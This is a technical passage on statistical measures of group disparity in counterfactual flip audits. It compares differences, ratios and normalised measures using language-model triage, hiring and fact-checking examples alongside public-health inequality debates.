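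- Flip rates of 10% and 7% pass the 5-point limit but fail the ratio limit, because 7/10 = 0.7.
- Flip rates of 45% and 37% fail the 5-point limit but pass the ratio limit, because 37/45 = 0.82.

Neither limit is stricter in general.

Yeh and colleagues also show how closely an auditor who knows the range of the rates can infer one measure from the other. If both rates lie between a and b, a difference of d implies a ratio index between d/b and d/(a + d). For flip rates between 10% and 45%, a 2-percentage-point difference implies an index between 0.044 and 0.167. For flip rates between 40% and 45%, the index is between 0.044 and 0.048, so the choice of measure hardly matters.

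They suggest taking the midpoint of this interval as an estimate of the index, with an error of at most (1 − a/b)/2. This bound is correct but much too loose. For rates from 40% to 45% it gives 0.056, which is larger than the index itself. Solving their condition for the worst case gives a bound of (1 − √(a/b))²/2, which is 0.0016 for the same rates.

### Random models and trained models

Yeh and colleagues used two datasets to see which combinations occur with real data. COMPAS records whether criminal defendants committed further crimes within two years, and the groups were African-American and Caucasian defendants. LIAR records whether political statements were lies, and the groups were Democratic and Republican speakers. The researchers generated 1.5 million logistic regression models by drawing the coefficients at random between −10 and 10. For each model, they compared the two groups'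 false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy.

Accuracy mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7 for both groups, and plotting the difference against the ratio index gave close to a straight line. The error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and a given difference could occur with almost any larger ratio index.

The researchers then removed race or party, and features that could stand in for them, from the models' inputs. Differences in error rates became small, but the ratio index still ranged from 0 to 1. Yeh and colleagues warn that a model without group information may satisfy a limit on the difference without any effort to make it fair, so meeting the limit is weak evidence of fairness.

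Most random models are useless as classifiers, so the researchers also trained some models. In one experiment, they added a penalty to the training objective for inequality, measured by either the difference or the ratio index. They tried 100 penalty weights, with 100 starting points for each. Both penalties produced models along nearly the same line. This may be because, algebraically, a penalty on the ratio index is a penalty on the difference with a different weight.

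In the other experiment, they used a Seldonian algorithm, a training method designed to guarantee, with high confidence, that a model stays within a fairness limit. They ran it 1,000 times for each of six limits. For false negative rates on COMPAS, models trained with a limit on the difference had a wide range of ratio indices, while models trained with a limit on the ratio stayed close to a line.

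Yeh and colleagues recommend that researchers use ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, such as a law that specifies the difference. They recommend that researchers who use differences report ratios too. Yeh and colleagues also asked five teams of authors at a leading fairness conference why they had chosen the difference, and all five said that earlier papers had used it.

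### Which ratio?

Someone who followed this advice could still miss a disparity, because a ratio depends on which of two complementary rates it compares, as it did with flips and unchanged decisions. In Yeh and colleagues' own example, a model wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high-risk, which gives a ratio index of 0.5. Comparing the percentages correctly cleared (98% and 99%) instead gives an index of about 0.01.

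Their finding about accuracy depends on the same choice. Accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in their experiment, so error rates covered the same range. For good models, the two ranges would be far apart. If accuracy lies between 90% and 100%, a 2-point gap gives a ratio index of 0.020 to 0.022 for accuracy, but 0.2 to 1 for errors. Accuracy would still give a nearly straight line, while the same models' error rates would be scattered.

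The case for ratios therefore applies only to rare outcomes. Yeh and colleagues come close to this position in their conclusion, where they recommend the ratio for metrics close to zero. That description covers flip rates of 2% and 4% but not 40% and 45%.

### The same gap in five triage models

*EQUITRIAGE* provides a test on language models. Its researchers wrote short patient descriptions from emergency-department records at a Boston hospital and added invented first names because the records contain none. Five models had to assign each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). For the gender swap, the researchers left out 22 patients whose complaints depend on sex, such as pregnancy, leaving 9,346 pairs. They collected 374,275 answers using four versions of the prompt.

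The researchers had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance. With the original prompt, the rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

The example above, a 1.9-point gap between white and Black patients in two of these models, looks different when all five models are compared. The flip rates in the table come from the audit, and the differences and ratios are calculated from those rates.

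| Model | White patients | Black patients | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.2% | 10.9% | 1.7 points | 1.18 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10.9% | 12.8% | 1.9 points | 1.17 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.4% | 13.5% | 1.1 points | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5% | 12.1% | 0.6 points | 1.05 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.1% | 45.0% | 1.9 points | 1.04 |

Nemotron is tied for the largest difference but has the smallest ratio. Its difference is nearly twice Mistral's, while its relative excess is less than half of Mistral's (4% against 9%). A hospital that wanted the smallest racial gap in sensitivity to gender could therefore justify choosing either model by citing a standard measure.

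These rates cover flips in both directions, so they do not show whether the gender swap hurts Black women or Black men.

### From a ratio to a net difference

To measure direction, *EQUITRIAGE* divides the number of flips that go against women by the number that go against men. This is the direction ratio, r = b/c, with women as group A. Together with the flip rate F, it is enough to recover the net difference. Since b = rc and b + c = Fn, where n is the number of pairs,

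b/n = rF/(r + 1) and c/n = F/(r + 1)

and subtracting gives

net difference = F(r − 1)/(r + 1)

The formula works only if every flip counts as going against one group or the other. That holds in this audit, because the researchers treat a flip as going against whichever version of the patient gets the less urgent level, and two different levels are never equally urgent. The published confidence intervals are consistent with this. If all 1,098 of Gemini's flips divide in the ratio 1.34 to 1, about 629 go against women and 469 against men. Those counts give a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.19 to 1.51, and the researchers report 1.19 to 1.52.

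The audit does not report net differences, so those below are calculated by applying the formula to its flip rates and direction ratios. A positive number means that women fare worse.

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
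| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

On a five-level scale, the net difference is the share of pairs in which the woman gets the less urgent level minus the share in which the man does. It ignores how far apart the two levels are. It also differs from the audit's own measure of group parity, which is the gap between women and men in the share of patients at level 1 or 2. Many flips do not cross the line between levels 2 and 3, so they count towards the net difference but not the parity gap.

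Mistral and Nemotron have the same direction ratio, and a statistical test in *EQUITRIAGE* did not detect a difference between them. But per 1,000 pairs, Mistral has about 5 more flips against men than against women, while Nemotron has about 18 more. Nemotron has a larger difference at the same ratio because it has far more flips in both directions.

The choice of measure also affects how the researchers classify the models. They put Gemini in a group with "directional female undertriage" (women given too low a priority) and describe Nemotron's tilt against men as small relative to its flip rate. Measured in points, the two tilts are about the same size, 1.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Nemotron, so a man triaged by Nemotron would have roughly as much reason to complain as a woman triaged by Gemini. The 95% intervals for the ratios correspond to about 1.0 to 2.4 points for Gemini and 0.4 to 3.0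 for Nemotron, so the data do not show which tilt is larger.

DeepSeek has both the largest ratio and the largest net difference. For that model, the two measures disagree only when subgroups are compared. The flip rate is 13.5% and the ratio is 1.87 among patients aged 18 to 44, compared with 10.2% and 1.97 among those aged 65 or over. Older women are therefore worse off by the ratio, but younger women are worse off by the net difference, which is 4.1 points for them and 3.3 for older women.

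A complaint with a very large ratio can also account for a modest part of the total disadvantage. DeepSeek's ratio is highest for chest pain, at 9.1, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. That surplus of 81 flips is roughly a fifth of the surplus across all complaints, which is about 410.

### Did the fix work?

The two measures can also disagree about whether changing the prompt made a model fairer. The researchers tried three alternatives to the original prompt. One told the model to ignore demographic details, one removed the name, age and gender from the description, and one asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows the cases where the choice of measure matters most.

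| Model and prompt | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| Gemini, told to ignore demographics | 11.7% | 1.10 | 0.6 points |
| Gemini, details removed | 0.5% | 1.22 | 0.05 points |
| DeepSeek, original | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| DeepSeek, step by step | 57.5% | 1.35 | 8.6 points |

For Gemini, the ratio is lower with the instruction to ignore demographics (1.10) than with the demographic details removed (1.22). But removing the details leaves a net difference of only about 0.05 points, or roughly five flips in 9,346 pairs, which is less than a tenth of the net difference with the instruction. The ratio of 1.22 comes from only about 50 flips, and its 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 2.20. Most of those flips are probably noise, because the two versions of each pair are almost identical once the details are gone.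 The ratio is a poor guide here because it measures the balance between the two kinds of flip, even when few flips remain.

DeepSeek's results show the opposite pattern. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the direction ratio from 2.15 to 1.35, but it raised the flip rate so much that the net difference nearly doubled. The audit's separate measure of group parity also worsened, as the gap between women and men in the share of patients at level 1 or 2 rose from 2.4 to 7.5 points. An auditor who tracked only the direction ratio would have recommended a prompt that put more women at a disadvantage.

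### The same conflict in public health

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for decades, because death and disease rates change over time much as flip rates change between prompts. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues reported in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (2007) that there was still no consensus on which measure is most meaningful.

*Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) gives a well-known example. Between 1990 and 2005, death rates from prostate cancer fell among both Black and white men in the United States. The difference between the two rates fell from 42.3 to 31.3 per 100,000, but the ratio rose from 2.18 to 2.38. This happened because the rate for Black men fell more in absolute terms (24 deaths per 100,000 against 13) but less in percentage terms (30.8% against 36.4%).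 Several studies looked only at the ratio and reported that the inequality had grown.

Obesity in American men instead rose, from 13.8% to 24.1% among the less educated and from 8.6% to 17.1% among the more educated. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41. DeepSeek's results with the step-by-step prompt follow the same pattern, with flips against both women and men becoming more common.

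The choice between differences and ratios has caused disputes in health research. *Use of relative and absolute effect measures in reporting health inequalities* (King, Harper and Young, 2012) describes a much-cited 1997 study that concluded that Scandinavian countries had larger socioeconomic inequalities in health than other Western European countries, despite their welfare states. Scandinavian researchers replied that this was true only of relative inequalities. A similar dispute arose over combination drug therapy for HIV, which greatly reduced deaths in all groups, but by a smaller percentage in some disadvantaged ones. Studies of ratios therefore found that the therapy had widened inequality, while studies of differences found that it had narrowed inequality.

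King and colleagues also reviewed 344 articles on health inequalities published in ten leading journals in 2009. Of these, 75% gave only relative measures, 18% gave only absolute measures and 7% gave both. Nearly half of the articles with only relative measures left out the underlying rates, so readers could not work out the difference. King and colleagues suggest that convention is one likely reason for these reporting choices. The five teams that Yeh and colleagues asked also followed convention, but the convention in their field was to use the difference. Convention in either field is therefore weak evidence about which measure is better.

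### Arguments for ratios and for differences

One argument for ratios, which King and colleagues attribute to Low and Low, is that when everyone's health is improving, a shrinking ratio guarantees a shrinking difference. This is correct because, as shown at the start of this section, the difference equals the ratio index multiplied by the larger rate, so if both fall, the difference must fall too. However, the difference can shrink without the ratio shrinking.

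The argument holds only if the larger rate falls. When rates rise, the ratio can shrink while the difference grows, as in the obesity and DeepSeek examples. Yeh and colleagues rely on the same condition when they argue that training on the ratio pushes the difference down further, because they have in mind error rates that fall during training. For audits, this suggests that a smaller ratio is good evidence of progress if a change to a model has reduced the flip rate of the worse-off group, but not if flips have become more common.

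Mackenbach and colleagues, by contrast, have argued that a smaller absolute difference should count as success, because relative differences are harder to reduce when health is improving. *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education* cites this as a pragmatic position, but points out that relative inequalities in mortality did improve in both Great Britain and the United States. This makes it hard to dismiss a relative target as impractical.

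Harper and colleagues think that technical arguments cannot settle which measure to use, because the choice is partly a value judgement. They argue that using the ratio alone implies that equality matters in itself, regardless of how many people die. They imagine a treatment that reduces prostate cancer death rates to 2.2 per 100,000 for Black men and 1.0 for white men. The ratio would be 2.2, slightly worse than in 1990, but almost nobody would die of the disease, and few people would think the situation had worsened. Harper and colleagues do not endorse any single measure, and ask researchers to report several and state the values behind their choice.

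Asada (2010) accepts that values matter but disputes this account of them. Asada argues that someone who cares only about inequality can use either measure to compare groups within one population, and that in almost all real comparisons between populations, the level of health in each group affects both measures. The choice between them is therefore not about whether equality matters in itself. King, Harper and colleagues (2010) replied in the same issue with *We'll take the red pill*.

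Asada's objection is easier to see if we ask what kind of change should leave inequality the same. *When the technical is also normative* distinguishes measures that stay constant when everyone's health is multiplied by the same number from measures that stay constant when everyone's health changes by the same amount. The ratio is of the first kind and the difference is of the second. Take a model with flip rates of 4% and 2%:

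- If both rates double to 8% and 4%, the ratio stays at 2 and the difference grows from 2 points to 4.
- If both rates rise by 10 points to 14% and 12%, the difference stays at 2 points and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.17.

Two people who care only about equality could disagree about which of these changes made the model less equal. They would be disagreeing about what equality is, as Asada suggests, not about how much it matters.

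The second change also shows a weakness in using ratios to judge models. A developer could improve the ratio by making the model less stable for everyone, without helping the group with the higher flip rate. The difference would not improve, but it would not reflect the harm either.

### Changes that come from the rate alone

Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, makes a more radical criticism of both measures. He argues that when an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between two groups' rates of having it tends to grow, even if nothing about the groups has changed, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink.

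Scanlan gives the example of a test that 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. The examiners then lower the pass mark so that only 5% of the advantaged group fail. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will fail. Nobody's ability has changed, but the ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, and the difference falls from 17 points to 8. Scanlan concludes that changes in these measures reveal little about the causes of a gap unless the analyst allows for how common the outcome is.

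The US National Center for Health Statistics took up part of this criticism. In 2005 its experts recommended always comparing rates of the adverse outcome, so that reports would at least be consistent. Their example was mammograms, which became more common between 1990 and 1998 among both white women (52.7% to 68.0%) and Hispanic women (45.2% to 60.2%). The ratio of white to Hispanic women's rates of having a mammogram moved towards 1, from 1.17 to 1.13, but the ratio of Hispanic to white women's rates of not having one moved away from 1, from 1.16 to 1.24.

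Scanlan objects that a convention only hides the problem, because whatever keeps some women from having a mammogram is the same whether we count those who had one or those who did not, so it cannot have become both stronger and weaker. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* asks decision-makers only to define the outcome consistently. A consistent definition prevents an auditor from switching between flips and unchanged decisions to get a better result, but it does not answer Scanlan's point about rare outcomes.

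His alternative is an "estimated effect size" that does not depend on how common the outcome is. He applies it to the shares of Black and white Americans with incomes below 125%, 100% and 75% of the poverty line. As the threshold falls, the ratio of these shares rises from 2.08 to 2.29 to 2.48, but the effect size barely changes (0.54, 0.55 and 0.54). Each effect size matches the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves of equal width that would produce the two groups' shares.

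The same calculation for white and Black patients in *EQUITRIAGE* gives about 0.10 for Gemini and 0.05 for Nemotron. By this measure Gemini is about twice as unequal, even though both models have a difference of 1.9 points. The result is the same whether we count flips or unchanged decisions. But the measure assumes that patients' closeness to a flip follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and that a flip occurs beyond a fixed cutoff. Examiners can check this kind of assumption against the full range of test scores, but an auditor with only two flip rates per model cannot, because two bell curves of equal width can reproduce any two rates between 0% and 100%.

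## What do normalised measures divide by, and what does that change?

A normalised measure divides a gap, or a number of flips, by another quantity. Dividing the gap by the larger rate gives the ratio index, but auditors have used many other divisors, and each one changes what the result means. In the first section's table of 1,000 hiring pairs, 80 flips go against group A and 40 against group B. Depending on the divisor, the same data give values from 0.04 to 0.33.

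The formulas below use b = 80 and c = 40 for these flips, y = 300 for the pairs with a yes in both versions, n = 1,000 for all pairs, and p_A = 34% and p_B = 38% for the selection rates.

### The average rate

One option is to divide the gap by the average of the two rates:

(p_B − p_A) / [(p_A + p_B)/2] = 0.04/0.36 = 0.11

The gap in selection rates is 11% of the average selection rate. Dividing by the average treats neither group as the reference, so swapping the groups changes only the sign of the result. Its absolute value ranges from 0, when the rates are equal, to 2, when one of them is zero.

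This measure carries the same information as the ratio index. If I is the ratio index, the gap over the average is 2I/(2 − I). This rises whenever I rises, so the two measures always rank models in the same order. The gap over the average is 0.67 for model 1, with flip rates of 4% and 2%, and 0.05 for model 2, with flip rates of 42% and 40%.

The weaknesses are also the same. Even a single flip in one group gives the maximum of 2 if the other group has none, and counting rejections instead of acceptances lowers the result for the hiring pairs from 0.11 to 0.04/0.64 = 0.06.

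### The largest possible gap

*On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) starts from the problem that the gap in acceptance rates between groups depends on the threshold as well as the model. Suppose a model scores loan applicants and a bank accepts everyone above some score. If the threshold is so high that the bank accepts nobody, or so low that it accepts everybody, the gap disappears, although the model's scores are the same. Near those extremes the gap must be small.

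Žliobaitė therefore divides the gap by the largest one possible at the same overall acceptance rate. That maximum occurs if the bank puts everyone in a single queue with the whole favoured group at the front. With π for the overall acceptance rate and α for the favoured group's share of applicants, it is

d_max = min[π/α, (1 − π)/(1 − α)]

The first term applies when there are too few places for everyone in the favoured group, so the other group gets none. The second applies when places are left over after everyone in the favoured group gets one.

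In a counterfactual test each case appears once for each group, so α is always ½. For the hiring pairs π is 36%, d_max is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72, and the normalised gap is 0.04/0.72 = 0.056. The normalised gap can range from −1 to 1.

The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Žliobaitė trained several classifiers to predict high incomes from a standard census dataset, in which the gap between men and women is 19.9 percentage points. A naive Bayes classifier with access to gender had a gap of 13.5 points, so it seemed to have reduced the inequality. But it also predicted high incomes less often, for 15.4% of people compared with 24.7% in the data. Its normalised gap was 0.60, compared with 0.54 in the data, so by this measure it had increased the inequality. A logistic regression without access to gender had a larger raw gap of 17.6 points but the same normalised gap of 0.60.

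Unlike the gap over the average, this measure has the same magnitude for acceptances and rejections. When α = ½, it equals half the gap over the average, calculated for the rarer outcome. Žliobaitė's *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) lists it alongside the plain difference, the most popular measure in early research on the subject.

The normalised gap is least informative when yes answers are very rare. If a model accepts only two of 1,000 applications, and accepts those two only in the B version, the normalised gap is 1, the worst possible value. A model that accepts every B version and no A version also scores 1.

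The argument for this divisor also assumes a single ranking of applicants and an adjustable threshold. A language model that answers "interview" or "do not interview" to one résumé at a time may have no such ranking. If so, a low acceptance rate is not an obvious reason to scale up the gap.

### The number of flips

Dividing the net number of flips against group A by the total number of flips gives the net direction:

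(b − c)/(b + c) = 40/120 = 0.33

The net direction is the share of flips that go against A (67%) minus the share that go against B (33%). It is 0 when flips hurt both groups equally often, and 1 or −1 when they all hurt the same group. If r is the direction ratio b/c, the net direction is (r − 1)/(r + 1), so each can be calculated from the other. Unlike r, the net direction always stays between −1 and 1, and it is still defined when c is zero.

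On its own, net direction has the same weakness as the direction ratio, because it doesn't reflect how many flips there are. Three flips in 10,000 pairs, all against group A, give a net direction of 1.

### Decisions that could have been lost

In 580 of the 1,000 pairs the applicant gets a no under either name. These pairs count in the denominator of the flip rate, but the applicants had no interview to lose. A conditional flip rate leaves them out and divides by the decisions that started on one side:

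- Yeses for the B version that disappear under an A name: b/(y + b) = 80/380 = 21%
- Yeses for the A version that disappear under a B name: c/(y + c) = 40/340 = 12%

Both rates run from 0% to 100%. As long as some pairs get two yeses, the first rate is larger than the second exactly when b is larger than c, so comparing them gives the right direction. If no pair gets two yeses, both rates are 100%, whatever b and c are.

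Auditors can also compare the flip rates among initial yeses and initial noes for a single version, but that comparison is less reliable. Changing every A name to a B name turns 40 of 340 yeses into noes (11.8%) and 80 of 660 noes into yeses (12.1%). Twice as many flips go against A as against B, but the percentages are almost equal because there are about twice as many noes as yeses to begin with. Comparing the percentages would therefore wrongly suggest that the name has no net effect.

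An early measure of this kind came from research on images. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues used a generative model to alter faces, for instance by adding facial hair, and checked whether a smile detector changed its answer. They counted changes separately for faces the detector had first classified as smiling and those it had classified as not smiling.

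### Cases favoured in either version

The Jaccard distance divides the flips by all cases that get a yes in at least one version:

(b + c)/(y + b + c) = 120/420 = 0.29

Of the applications that get an interview under at least one of the two names, 29% get it under only one. The distance is 0 if the same applications succeed in both versions and 1 if no application succeeds in both. It doesn't indicate which name is favoured.

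Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, applied this distance to a model that detects toxic comments. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the name of a controversial public figure, and compared the sets of comments labelled toxic before and after the replacement. Averaged over names, the distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic.

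Prabhakaran and colleagues say this "roughly suggests" that 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could flip. The distance is not exactly that share, because its denominator also includes comments that become toxic only after the change. Suppose 60 comments are toxic in both versions, 20 only with the original pronoun and 20 only with the name that replaces it. The distance is 40/100 = 0.40, but only 20 of the 80 comments first labelled toxic, or 25%, lose the label. If every flip had gone from non-toxic to toxic, no comment first labelled toxic would have lost the label.

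The distance also depends heavily on how rare the favoured (or here, toxic) label is. Adding 5,000 pairs with two noes to the hiring example would cut the flip rate from 12% to 2% but leave the Jaccard distance at 0.29. The label's rarity may explain why Prabhakaran and colleagues found that the distance remained large at high toxicity thresholds, even though scores moved less for highly toxic comments. Few comments reach a high threshold, so a small number of flips is large relative to the number that do.

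Other researchers report the complement, Jaccard similarity, for which higher is better. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, uses it to compare recommendations for a user with a stated demographic trait against those for a neutral user. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.30 and 0.34 in two versions of the test. These averages are close to the score for two ten-item lists that share half their items, which is 5/15 = 0.33 because each replaced item adds one item to the combined list.

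### Disagreement expected by chance

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement between two raters. An auditor can treat the A and B versions as the raters and compare how often they agree, P_o, with how often they would agree by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

Here P_o is 0.88. If the model decided each version independently but kept the same selection rates, both would get a yes in 0.34 × 0.38 = 12.9% of pairs and a no in 0.66 × 0.62 = 40.9%, so P_e is 0.538. Kappa is 0.74, and one minus kappa is 0.26. In terms of flips,

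1 − κ = (1 − P_o)/(1 − P_e) = 0.12/0.462 = 0.26

The model flips about a quarter as often as it would if its two decisions about the same application were unrelated. A result of 0 means no flips, 1 means as many as chance would produce, and the maximum is 2.

"Chance" here refers to unrelated decisions. It is not the noise floor, which comes from repeating or rewording the same prompt.

Kappa depends on how common yeses are. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, a model gives two yeses in 5, flips in 10 (five each way) and gives two noes in 985. The flip rate is only 1%, but the rate expected by chance is only 1.98%, so one minus kappa is 0.51, about twice the value for the hiring pairs. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes such a case with three language models labelling the same answers. In one category nearly every label was "false", so the models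 agreed on a high percentage of answers but had a low kappa. The researchers concluded that the models did not agree on which few answers deserved a "true". For a job with very few interviews, it may be more useful to know whether the yeses agree than how often answers flip overall.

A common correction is the prevalence-adjusted kappa, 2P_o − 1. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reports both kappa and the adjusted version for a check on which papers to include in a review. In each of two comparisons with a human reviewer, 48 of 53 decisions matched. The adjusted kappa was 0.81 in both, but kappa was 0.78 in one and 0.79 in the other because P_e depends on how many papers each side includes. For an audit of flips, the correction removes the normalisation, since one minus the adjusted kappa is twice the flip rate (0.24 for the hiring pairs).

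Kappa also does not account for the direction of flips, and one minus kappa can even be slightly lower when flips are one-sided. It is 0.260 with 60 flips against each group and 0.256 with all 120 against A, because the two selection rates are further apart in the second case and chance would produce more disagreement.

### The standard deviation

Cohen's d divides an average difference by a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. For paired yes-or-no decisions, each pair can count as 1 if the flip goes against A, −1 if it goes against B, and 0 if there is no flip. The average is then the net difference m, and with F for the flip rate,

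d = m/√(F − m²) = 0.04/√(0.12 − 0.0016) = 0.12

The usual labels for d are small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8, but d has no upper limit. If every pair flipped against A, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be infinite.

Because the flip rate is in the denominator, extra flips make d smaller when the net difference stays the same. A model with 40 flips against A and none against B has the same net difference as the model in the example and a third as many flips, but its d is 0.20 instead of 0.12. An auditor who chose the model with the lower d would therefore choose the less stable one.

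Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found this effect in *Probable but Not Valid*. They gave models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, changed one detail at a time and asked how each employee would answer a questionnaire about work. They compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of text. Changing the employee's education moved the decision models' answers by a median of 0.22 standard deviations of real people's answers, and the ordinary models' by 0.32, but the median d was 1.06 for the decision models and 0.68 for the ordinary ones. For gender, too, the decision models had the smaller shift (0.03 against 0.06) but the larger d (0.31 against 0.17).

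Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė explain that a nearly deterministic model shifts every respondent by almost the same amount, so the standard deviation that d divides by is tiny. In their words, d then measures "how uniform a reaction is rather than how large it is". Their earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), therefore reports the shift in human standard deviations alongside d.

Absolute differences also cause a problem, because their average is above zero even if neither group is favoured. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, had five models explain the same decision about people from different groups, then measured gaps in features such as length and hedging. Veldanda calculated d from the absolute value of each gap and reports values from 0.46 to 0.86. If the signed gaps followed a bell curve centred on zero, d calculated this way would be about 1.3,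 which counts as very large. The reported values therefore do not show that one group gets worse explanations, and Veldanda reports signed differences separately for that purpose. For yes-or-no flips, the absolute version of d is √[F/(1 − F)], which is 0.37 for the hiring pairs however the flips divide between the two directions.

Cohen's h is designed for comparing two percentages. It first stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where proportions vary less from sample to sample:

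h = 2 arcsin √p_B − 2 arcsin √p_A = 1.328 − 1.245 = 0.083

The size of Cohen's h ranges from 0 to π and is the same whether it is calculated from acceptance or rejection rates. It gives more weight to gaps between rare outcomes than the difference does, but less than the ratio does. The ratio indices of models 1 and 2 differ by a factor of ten, but their h values, 0.12 and 0.04, differ by a factor of about three.

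Because h stretches gaps near 0% and 100%, it can make a difference look important when there is very little evidence for it. In *Judge AI* by Posner and Saran (2026), GPT-4o and 31 US federal judges decided versions of the same simulated war-crimes appeal. In one version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 24 of 25 runs (96%), the judges did so every time, and law students did so 92% of the time. GPT-4o differs from each group by 4 percentage points, but h is 0.40 for the judges and 0.17 for the students. Posner and Saran call the gap with the judges meaningful, but it comes from one GPT-4o decision and roughly eight judges, and the paper's significance test gives a p-value above 0.99.

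### The size of the disfavoured group

Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking machine-learning models for bias, includes a "counterfactual fliptest" that does not edit prompts. For each person in the disfavoured group, it finds the most similar people in the favoured group and checks whether the model treats them differently. The formula in AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* is

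FT = (F⁺ − F⁻)/n_d

F⁺ is the number of people in the disfavoured group who get an unfavourable decision while their matches get a favourable one, F⁻ is the number in the opposite situation, and n_d is the group's size. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the group does worse than its matches.

If A is the disfavoured group and each A version is matched to its own B version, then F⁺ = b, F⁻ = c and n_d = n. The flip test gives 40/1,000 = 0.04, the net difference. Flips in opposite directions therefore cancel, unlike in the *FlipTest* method of Black and colleagues.

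When an auditor matches real people instead of editing prompts, the choice of which group to call disfavoured can change the size of the flip test's result as well as its sign. Suppose the model rejects 50 of 100 women, and all 50 most resemble the same accepted man. If each person has one match and no other matched pair gets different decisions, the test gives 50/100 = 0.5. If the auditor starts from 100 men instead, that man has only one match, and the result has a magnitude of 1/100 = 0.01.

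### The same 120 flips in three patterns

The table adds two cases with the same flip rate of 12% and the same 300 pairs with two yeses. The flips hurt both groups equally in one case and all hurt A in the other.

| Measure | Formula | b = 80, c = 40 | b = 60, c = 60 | b = 120, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap over average rate | (p_B − p_A)/[(p_A + p_B)/2] | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gap over largest possible gap | (p_B − p_A)/d_max | 0.056 | 0 | 0.17 |
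| Net direction | (b − c)/(b + c) | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| B's yeses lost under an A name | b/(y + b) | 21% | 17% | 29% |
| A's yeses lost under a B name | c/(y + c) | 12% | 17% | 0% |
| Jaccard distance | (b + c)/(y + b + c) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| One minus kappa | (1 − P_o)/(1 − P_e) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Cohen's d | m/√(F − m²) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p_B − 2 arcsin √p_A | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
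| Clarify flip test | (b − c)/n_d | 0.04 | 0 | 0.12 |

The Jaccard distance and kappa do not distinguish a model that always hurts group A from one that hurts both groups equally. Most of the other measures are zero for a model that changes 12% of its decisions because of a name, as long as those changes hurt both groups equally. Only the two conditional flip rates, taken together, reflect both how often the name changes a decision and whether the changes hurt one group more.

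### Which fact-checking model is worst?

The fact-checking study by Chalehchaleh and colleagues reports plain, directional and conditional flip rates for each of its six models, so it can show how conclusions depend on the measure. A directional flip rate is the number of changes in one direction, such as from "true" to "false", divided by the total number of statements. The net difference is the difference between the two directional rates.

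The table compares the male and female versions for four of the models. The net direction and Qwen-3's flip rate are calculated from the study's figures.

| Model | Flip rate | Net difference | Net direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 23.6% | 2.2 points against men | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 14B | about 14% | 0.8 points against women | 0.06 |
| Qwen-3 14B | about 7% | 0.7 points against women | 0.10 |
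| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.5% | 0.3 points against men | 0.04 |

Llama-3.2 3B is by far the worst of the four by flip rate and net difference. Qwen-3 is slightly worse by net direction, although it changes far fewer verdicts. GPT-4.1 Mini looks best in every column, and the researchers describe it as their most stable model. But if the neutral version is included, its three verdicts differ on 13.9% of statements, compared with 9.8% for Qwen-3.

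The other two models, Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, each have a net difference of 2.3 points against men, barely more than Llama-3.2 3B's 2.2. The study treats a Cohen's d of at least 0.1 as practically meaningful, so the bias against male speakers counts as meaningful in Gemma-3 (d = 0.112) and Llama-3.1 8B (d = 0.114) but not in Llama-3.2 3B (d = 0.098), even though it has a flip rate of almost one in four.

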